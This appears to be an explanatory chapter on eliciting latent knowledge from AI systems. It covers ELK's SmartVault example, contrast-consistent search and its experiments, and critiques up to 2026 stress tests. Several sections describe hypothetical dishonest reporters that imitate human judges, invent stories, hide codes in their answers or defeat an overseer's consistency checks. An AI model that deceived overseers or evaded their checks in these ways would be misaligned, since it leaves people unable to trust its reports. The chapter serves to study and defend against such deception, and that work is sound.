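Reading-comprehension questions may give cross-examination little to correct, since only 8% of the wrongly decided debates in Michael and colleagues' study hinged on slight differences in meaning. Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words much more in the physics experiments, so questions like the ones used there would test the method more fairly.

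## Contrast-consistent search for latent knowledge

Debate and cross-examination use only what an AI system says. Developers could also examine the system's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which may contain knowledge it never states. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, asked how developers could train a model to report this knowledge.

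"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The footage would look the same in both cases.

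However, the predictor can predict the footage of the screen correctly only if it has inferred that the screen will be there. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

### The human simulator

Developers can train the reporter on simple cases, in which people are sure what happened, but two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A direct translator translates the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person would conclude from them. When the thief uses a screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

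Training on simple cases gives developers no way to choose between them. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies the mistake.

To create harder cases, someone could operate the vault, try to fool people watching the footage, and then label it correctly. These cases would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Developers could also use debate to teach people more about the world so that they could label more cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate works as well as anyone hopes, gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, might discover things that people could learn only with far more computation, even with AI assistants. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people would then pass every test but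 miss any tampering that relies on those discoveries.

Another idea is to prefer simple reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even the question "How many people are in the room?" requires a long definition of "people". The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

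Christiano and colleagues want a method that works no matter how the predictor makes its predictions, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They present these counterexamples as possible, not necessarily likely.

### Consistency checks on a reporter

One proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two situations involve nearly the same actions and footage, but in one the screen tears and a person can see the tampering. A human simulator will report tampering only in that case, and this inconsistency should make an overseer suspicious.

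The overseer could also look for odd statistical patterns. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping him, and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some action sequences also have a harmless-looking property *X*, such as reading one memory location over and over, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor knows that *X* raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see *X*, but think the chance is still 1%. Over many cases with *X*, the two reporters would answer as follows:

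| How often the reporter says that | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| The vault stopped the thief | 1% | 25% |
| Both happened | 0.5% | Under 1% |
| *Both, if the two were unrelated* | *0.5%* | *6%* |

The diamond appears safe in about half of these cases. The human simulator assigns the two explanations equal probability and needs only one each time, so it hardly ever reports both. An overseer could penalise reporters whose answers are negatively correlated in this way.

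A dishonest reporter could learn to pass this check too. It would start with the human simulator's answers, identify patterns an overseer would find suspicious, and change some answers to remove those patterns without contradicting the footage. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, as they are about *X*. Querying the predictor each time might take more computation than answering honestly, but a model only slightly better than people's might be enough. If people's model of the world has size *N*, the better one might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, so the dishonest reporter could run the better model many times and still use less computation than a direct translator.

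Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of consistency checks can be cheated somehow, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that cheating is always easy. If the overseer picks situations at random, the reporter has to give answers consistent with other answers it hasn't seen, much like the separated provers in an interactive proof. They describe their own argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive.

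Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers would meet this expectation because the predictor itself connects the two facts, perhaps through a strong link between two neurons. A human simulator's answers would meet it because the simulator searches for stories that people find believable. Christiano and colleagues could not yet say precisely what counts as a reason, or how to reward the right kind.

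### A reporter that makes up a story

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes several that try to exploit a weakness of the human simulator, which gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answers depend on what really happened. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's activations.

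A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the activations as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw some footage would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond was safe and a 10% chance of tampering. The reporter uses the activations to generate a number from 0 to 99. If the number is below 10, it reports tampering, and otherwise it says the diamond is safe. It then answers every other question about that footage to match. Its answers vary between situations with identical footage, and each set of answers is internally consistent, but the number is unrelated to whether the diamond is there.

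Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system, for example by letting it guess the predictor's activations. Random stories would be hard for the second system to use, but the reporter could turn its answers into a code, either through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't settle. Some proposals used consistency rules to stop the reporter from choosing those answers one by one. The Alignment Research Center replied that many facts are too loosely connected for such rules to determine them, an extreme example being what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions. But whenever tampering is plausible, the footage doesn't show whether it happened, so the consistency rules may leave the reporter free to answer that question, the most important one, either way.

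### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took a more practical approach. They didn't ask for a method that works however a model thinks. They asked whether existing language models represent truth simply enough for a small probe to find it without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the model itself unchanged:

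1. Take a set of yes/no questions and complete each one with "yes" and with "no". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations φ(*x*) at the end of each, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and the average of all the "no" versions from each "no" version.
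4. Train a probe that turns the resulting activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ* · φ(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here φ(*x*) stands for the activations after step 3, and *θ* is the list of weights. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each statement's activations lie along it.

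Step 3 matters because the two halves of a pair differ in two ways. One is true and the other false, but one also ends in "yes" and the other in "no". Suppose a single activation responds to both differences:

| Statement | True? | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | True | 6 | +1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | False | 4 | −1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | False | 1 | −1 |
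| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | True | 3 | +1 |

The "yes" versions average 5 and the "no" versions average 2. Before the subtraction, a probe could use a threshold of 3.5 to classify every "yes" as true and every "no" as false, which is perfectly consistent but useless. After the subtraction, the sign of the activation shows which statements are true. This works only if the questions have a mix of answers. If the right answer were always "yes", the subtraction would also remove the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their experiments.

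### The two losses

Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Let *p*⁺ be the probability the probe gives to the "yes" version of a question and *p*⁻ the probability it gives to the "no" version. Since exactly one of the two is true, the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]².

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss, which is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two versions a probability near zero:

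[min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all the pairs. For three example pairs it works out as follows:

| Pair | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradictory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The confidence loss would not be enough by itself either, because a probe could assign every statement a probability of 0. Its confidence loss would then be 0, but its consistency loss would be 1. When the two losses are added, the lowest total for a probe that ignores its input is 0.20, reached by outputting 0.4 for every statement. A much lower loss means that the probe has found some difference between the two statements in each pair.

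After training, the probe's two probabilities may not add up exactly to 1, so Burns and colleagues average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ to get the probability that the answer is "yes". They train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the version with the lowest loss.

### Which side is true?

The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, because reversing every verdict of a consistent probe leaves the loss unchanged. If the probe gave 0.1 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.9 to the "no" version, the loss would still be 0.01. Reversing every answer also left the earlier networks of "same" and "opposite" relations consistent.

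An overseer who knows the answer to one question could tell which group holds the true statements, provided the probe classifies that question correctly. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that needs no labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "22 + 59 = 237" in group B. If the groups separate true from false, one statement is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" in group B, then B is the false group.

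This works because the overseer knows what "and" means. She can use the combined statement as an anchor because she knows it is false, even without knowing which of its parts is false. But the model must also understand such combinations, and the probe must classify them correctly. Burns and colleagues offered this as a solution in principle and didn't use it in their experiments. Instead, they compared the probe's verdicts with the correct answers, both as given and with true and false swapped, and reported the higher accuracy. This gave CCS a small advantage, since random guessing on a test set of 400 questions would score about 52% under this rule instead of 50%.

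### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive, which topic an article is about, whether one sentence follows from another, and which ending fits a story. They took up to 1,000 examples from each set, trained the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares contrast-consistent search (CCS) with asking the model directly, without examples, and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The paper adjusts these direct answers so that each model chooses each option half the time, which makes the comparison harder for CCS. It also reports results for probes trained on the correct labels, to show how well a probe could do with that information.

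| Model | Direct answers | CCS | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten question sets. Its direct answers were 90.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

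The average gain of four percentage points is modest, and without T5 it would be just under two. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between direct answers and the probes trained with correct labels. But it was surprising that a method without labels could compete with the model's own answers at all. Its accuracy also varied only about half as much as theirs between different wordings of the questions.

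The probe often worked on kinds of question it had not been trained on. After training only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy across the question sets, slightly more than when Burns and colleagues trained it separately on each set. This makes it less likely that the probe had merely learned a quirk of one set.

Another test used a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words, and put the proposed label in the middle of the text. The model's output at the end of the text should then reveal little about whether a review was positive. Answers based on that output were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for CCS. The activations therefore contained information that was hard to recover from the output.

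### Misleading prompts

If CCS finds what a model knows, it should keep working when the model says something false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the models to imitate these answers and make more mistakes.

Most of the models were hardly affected. UnifiedQA's direct answers, however, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. That CCS result came from probing activations in the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. When the probe used the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the direct answers.

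The test is also a poor imitation of lying. Burns and colleagues found that putting correct answers before each question had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may simply have struggled with an unfamiliar format. They acknowledged that they hadn't tested CCS on an actively deceptive model, because they knew of no suitable experiment.

CCS also requires a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. A model might be able to work out that a statement is false but not do so because its task doesn't require it. Its activations would then contain no judgment for the probe to find.

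### Could it work on superhuman models?

People could easily answer the questions in these experiments, so a feature for "what is true" and a feature for "what people would say" would have given nearly the same answers. High accuracy therefore can't show whether the probe found the equivalent of a direct translator or of a human simulator. Collin Burns accepted this and suspected that models of the time represented only something like what people would say, but he argued that a more developed version of the method could work on models that know more than people do.

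His argument begins with the lack of labels. A method that learns from human judgements may fail once people can no longer judge the answers. CCS never uses those judgements, so Burns saw less reason for it to break down at that point. His further claims differ in how much evidence they had:

| Claim | Evidence in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Language models represent something close to truth for statements that people can check | Experiments on six models |
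| A superhuman model will do the same for statements that nobody can check | Conjecture |
| Only a few of its features will behave like truth | Conjecture |
| Developers can find all of those features | Conjecture, with a suggested method |
| They can then pick out the model's own view without labels | Conjecture, with suggested tests |

Burns expected models to represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. For example, if the first half of a document is accurate, the second half probably is too. He extended this to superhuman models by imagining one that is given a list of questions too hard for any person, each with the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. A good predictor that knew the answer should continue the pattern by giving it. Burns argued that to do so, the model would need to represent whether the earlier answers were true. But a model might have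 superhuman knowledge that it never connects to statements in ordinary language, much as a game-playing program can evaluate a position without describing it. Burns thought developers could probably overcome this by changing the model's prompt or training.

He expected few features to behave like truth because representing many points of view at once is of little use to a model. It may often help to represent what is true and what people in general believe, but rarely what Bill Gates in particular would think of a statement. To find all the candidates, developers could train one probe, then look for another that also has a low loss but gives verdicts uncorrelated with the first probe's. Even if this produced 1,024 candidates, ten further yes/no facts would be enough to single one out.

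Burns suggested separating the model's view from the human one with questions that only a superhuman model could answer. People don't know the answers, so the feature for what people would say should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. This test would fail on questions where people are confidently wrong, as viewers of the SmartVault's footage would be, but developers could identify the right feature on questions that leave people unsure and then apply it to the footage.

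The test also assumes that the confident feature is the true one. The reporter that makes up stories would also be confident about questions people can't answer. A linear probe is too simple to invent stories by itself, so this would be a problem only if the model already represented something similar. Burns considered one such case, in which a model also represents what a misaligned AI would say. If developers had both features but didn't know which was which, they could look at the statements on which the two disagree. A deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so these disagreements should be easier to predict from the activations involved in simulating the liar. Burns presented this only as a rough sketch, and his whole argument assumes that the model doesn't try to disguise its own activations.

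An early reader agreed with much of this but thought the lack of labels mattered less than Burns suggested. If a model represents truth as a single direction, a probe trained on labelled easy questions should find it too, because other ways of fitting the labels are more complicated. If truth is not represented so simply, CCS may fail as well. The important question is therefore how simply a model represents facts that people don't know, and experiments on questions people can answer provide little evidence about that. The reader thought there was a better than even chance that models would still represent truth simply for some time after they surpassed people. Burns estimated the chance at about 75% to 80%, but most of this came from the possibility that developers could easily modify a model to make it do so. Both wanted tests on models that don't get their knowledge from human writing,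 such as Go-playing programs.

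## Why a consistent feature need not be the truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite verdicts on the two halves of each contrast pair. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would meet this requirement. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can meet the requirement perfectly.

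### Bananas in film reviews

Suppose a developer wants a probe that tells positive film reviews from negative ones. Each contrast pair consists of a review followed by the word "positive" and the same review followed by "negative". The probe gives these versions the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The following probe ignores the reviewer's opinion and responds only to whether the review mentions a banana:

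| Review | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Wonderful, especially the banana scene" | 1 | 0 | Positive (right) |
| B. "Wonderful from start to finish" | 0 | 1 | Negative (wrong) |
| C. "Dull, apart from the banana scene" | 1 | 0 | Positive (wrong) |
| D. "Dull from start to finish" | 0 | 1 | Negative (right) |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. No probe can have a lower loss, but this one is right only half the time.

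The general proof is just as short. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have some feature and 0 for the rest, and take the probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are:

- Consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0.
- Confidence: [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

The probe's final prediction is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which equals *h*, so the probe reproduces the feature exactly, whatever the feature is.

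There are 16 ways to label four reviews as positive or negative, and each has a probe that produces it with zero loss. The loss compares only the two halves of each pair, not one review with another. An overseer who relied on the loss alone would have to establish the answer for every review separately, as with the 500 unconnected pairs of questions earlier.

A second theorem shows how to turn one zero-loss probe into another. For any feature, reversing both of the probe's verdicts on every pair that has the feature keeps the loss at zero, because opposite verdicts stay opposite and confident ones stay confident. The new verdicts are the exclusive-or of the old verdicts and the feature, which is "yes" when exactly one of the two is "yes". For example, reversing a perfectly accurate probe's verdicts on reviews B and C turns it into the banana probe.

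Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues extended this result to probes with any loss. Reversing a pair replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. This leaves the consistency loss unchanged but can change the confidence loss, because Burns and colleagues' formula gives a lower loss for probabilities near 0 but not for those near 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a confidence loss of 0.04, but the reversed pair, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues corrected the formula to treat 0 and 1 alike, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.01. With this correction, any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of verdicts with the same loss.

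### What a linear probe can represent

CCS uses a linear probe, not an arbitrary one. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't reproduce a feature that the model doesn't represent in a simple enough form. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit on their theorems, which show that the misleading probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

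Requiring a probe to be linear does little to restrict its answers to the training questions. Suppose a model has 4,000 activations and the developer trains the probe on 600 pairs of statements. The probe has more weights than there are statements, so it can usually fit almost any mixture of verdicts. Most of these probes would fail on new questions because they would only have memorised the old ones. A probe that still works on new questions must be using something the model represents, but that could be a feature other than truth.

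A probe that merely detected the word "banana" would have a high consistency loss, because the word appears in both halves of a pair and the probe would give both the same output. To have a low loss, the probe needs an activation that responds to a combination, such as "banana" together with "positive". Truth is also a combination, as a commenter pointed out on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post by Sam Marks. Whether the statement "this review is positive" is true depends on both the review and the word at the end. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites Marks's evidence that language models represent exclusive-ors even of unrelated features.

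If several features can reach a low loss, consistency doesn't determine which one the probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the outcome then depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and that the probe usually learns the most salient feature.

Laurito and colleagues explain why. They call a feature salient if activations vary widely along its direction. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction, after the usual subtraction has made each average zero. The variance of the difference between them is

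E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*),

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which allows confident verdicts. The last term adds to the total when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the verdicts consistent. A direction with a large variance therefore tends to have a low loss.

For example, suppose truth moves the activations one unit to either side of zero along one direction, and the banana feature moves them three units along another. With a weight of 1, a probe reading the truth direction gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, for a loss of 0.072. A probe reading the banana direction with the same weight gives 95% and 5%, for a loss of 0.002. A larger weight would also bring the loss for truth close to zero, but training starts from small weights and reduces the loss faster along the banana direction.

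If CCS finds a feature because it is salient, a method that ignores consistency should work about as well. Burns and colleagues had already tried one based on principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the difference between the two halves of each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Scott Emmons later calculated from their results that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods' predictions agreed more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Most of the success of CCS may therefore come from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss.

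### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether they could deliberately make the probes detect a feature other than the truth. They used the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe 50 times with different random seeds.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS and PCA both classified the reviews accurately without these words. With the words, their accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. PCA still did well when the task was to identify the topic of a text, because the right answer was more salient than the planted words. The instruction-trained T5 was also more resistant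 to the distraction.

Real data rarely contain such an artificial feature, so the researchers next added an opinion to the prompt. They introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes mostly learned to predict Alice's stated opinion rather than the review's sentiment. One statement was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-trained T5 needed about five repetitions. But the probes may not have picked up anything as sophisticated as Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

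A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion on the final question. The examples in the prompt showed her identifying topics correctly, except for texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. On those texts, almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes predicted Alice's answer rather than the correct topic, even though they stayed accurate on other topics. PCA was mostly unaffected.

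Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this last result on three smaller models. Almost all their CCS probes stayed accurate, and none tracked Alice's view of companies. They suspect that the smaller models don't represent her opinion as clearly. But when asked directly, the models imitated her. Mistral-7B's accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. The probes recovered right answers that the models no longer gave, which is what Burns and colleagues designed CCS to do. CCS worked here because the right answer happened to be the more salient feature.

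The wording of an ordinary prompt can also matter. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and told Chinchilla that a careful Professor Smith was answering. The probes became more accurate, but they also improved without the professor, as long as the prompt kept the instructions to read questions literally and avoid myths. The theory behind CCS gives no basis for choosing between prompts, and a developer can't compare the probes' accuracy under each prompt without labels.

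### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair. This mostly cancels whatever differs between the halves, including which one is true.
2. Group pairs whose averages are similar. If "banana" is a salient word, reviews that mention it should end up in one group and the rest in another.
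3. Subtract the average activations separately within each group, and rescale the results.
4. Train the probe as usual.

The four film reviews show why the grouping helps. Suppose the activation below responds three times as strongly to the banana feature as to truth. The numbers are for the "positive" version of each review:

| Review | Activation | Average of its group | After subtracting the group average |
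|---|---|---|---|
| A. Positive, banana | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B. Positive, no banana | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| C. Negative, banana | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D. Negative, no banana | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The average of all four activations is zero, so the original subtraction would change nothing and the sign would show which reviews mention a banana. Subtracting each group's average instead makes the sign show which reviews are positive.

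Laurito and colleagues reported the following accuracies for Mistral-7B, along with those of a probe trained on correct labels:

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with groups | PCA | PCA with groups | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Factual claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
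| Factual claims, literal instructions | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Factual claims, professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Grouping helped greatly with planted words. With Alice's opinion, it also helped CCS but hardly changed PCA's results, and it made the probes worse on Phi-2, one of the other five models. Grouping did not change the effect of the prompt on factual claims. The labelled probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was present each time, but the instructions made it easier to find without labels. Laurito and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

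Cluster normalisation did less well in a later test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied it to mathematics problems in which the prompt reported a professor's answer, and it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. This may be because the planted words and Alice's opinions took only two forms, which made the groups easy to find, while the professor gave a different number for each problem.

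In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) present a way to measure the consistency of CCS probes, not to make them more accurate. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as their negations. A probe that gives both statements in a pair a high probability is inconsistent. The researchers also replaced "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the scores of models that had separated the statements well, so the probes for those models were responding to the negation. But safe statements usually sound kinder than harmful ones, so a probe that detected kindness could pass many of these checks.

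Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that the models did not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, although CCS and many other probes assume this symmetry. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false. Common probing methods did not find a direction that worked reliably on other data, and in some settings they were less accurate than asking the model. Their probe has a third category, "neither", which CCS excludes by forcing each pair of verdicts to be opposite.

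Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra consistency rules would solve the basic problem. A rule linking different questions could exclude the banana feature, because mentions of bananas don't follow the rules of logic. But a sensible person's beliefs mostly do, so a feature that tracks what such a person believes would satisfy the rule too. Burns had argued that models would represent few such points of view, but Farquhar and colleagues think they probably represent many, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help predict text on the internet.

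Burns's plan to pick out the right candidate with a few yes/no facts could handle more candidates. However, the candidates must disagree about those facts, and an overseer can't use a fact she doesn't know to separate the truth from what people like her believe. In a post about their results, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a chance of over 95% that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, and a chance of about 70% that consistency-based methods without labels in general would not.

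### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, asked whether newer methods had overcome these problems. They included methods that use labels from an easier task, in the hope that a probe trained on easy questions will also work on hard ones. They compared:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | The model's own preference between two answers |
| Bootstrapped examples | Direct answers, with examples that the model labelled itself |
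| CCS and PCA | Activations on unlabelled hard questions |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Activations and labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | The CCS loss on hard questions plus the labels on easy ones |
| Ensembles | Weighted votes of 128 or 256 probes, with weights based on either agreement with one another or success on the easy task |

They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for most tests and the 70-billion-parameter version for some. Neither had the training to follow instructions that had made T5 more resistant to distraction. For comparison, they tested random baselines and methods with access to the correct labels.

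#### Salient distractions

The researchers took school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each, then added a cue favouring one solution at random. When the cue was a remark that a professor had given that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the cue was extra punctuation in one solution, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when it was a change of tense, within 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model.

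Their next test used a distraction already present in LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's verdicts matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of every method except the ensembles of PCA probes. A small model may not know whether many politicians' claims are true, which would make the task hard for any method. But an overseer who asked whether statements were correct would have received classifications by political leaning, with no indication of the difference.

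The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped examples gave verdicts that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The PCA ensembles that had done well on political statements failed here, so no method did well on both datasets.

#### Unbalanced data

An overseer looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. Canavan and colleagues explain that this should be a problem for CCS, because its subtraction step works best when "yes" and "no" are correct equally often in the data.

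In the mathematics test, however, CCS and PCA did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues call the success after training on wrong solutions surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps some solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave variation along the truth direction even after the subtraction. Right solutions may vary less in this way, but nobody has tested this explanation.

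The results were worse on a more realistic task. The data came from AI agents that ran ten commands on a computer, either to do an assigned job or to download and run dummy malware. The researchers trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%.

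With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 75%. It reached 87% on the larger Llama model. It wasn't trained on the command sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the smaller model it scored only 67%, although CCS could reach 75% with balanced data.

Even with balanced data, most methods did poorly. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, attributes this partly to distracting features such as the length of the answer. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have earned part of its score by recognising that model's commands, without detecting any malice.

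#### Questions without a factual answer

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, for example that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. The researchers edited these claims so that none was objectively right or wrong. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variance in the scores came from variation among the mathematics scores. The measure is

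½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

where *G* is the set of mathematics scores and *X* is an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. Suppose the mathematics scores are +1 and −1 in equal numbers. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 100%. If political claims also score +1 and −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. It can fall below 50% if the political scores vary more, or if the two kinds of question have very different average scores.

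Every method without labels for these questions scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If both kinds of question had the same average score, 60% on this measure would mean that the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. So either the methods assigned about as much confidence to contested political values as to arithmetic, or they had found something other than truth.

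Some of the unsupervised methods learned to separate mathematics from politics, which was easy because the questions were an artificial mixture of the two. The method with bootstrapped examples classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its verdicts were consistent with one another, but there was no fact for them to match. An overseer who used such a method on questions about values could mistake the model's political leaning for knowledge.

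The combined probes and ensembles sometimes did better than older methods, but none did so reliably. The experiments left out several approaches, including methods that train the whole model and those with more elaborate consistency rules. They also did not include a model that deliberately interferes with the probe.

### Failures that nobody sees

Canavan and colleagues could report these failures because they had the correct answers. Unsupervised methods are most useful to an overseer who doesn't have the correct answers. If she used a probe to find AI systems breaking the law in ways that people don't notice, she couldn't count the cases it missed. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail silently until the consequences were catastrophic.

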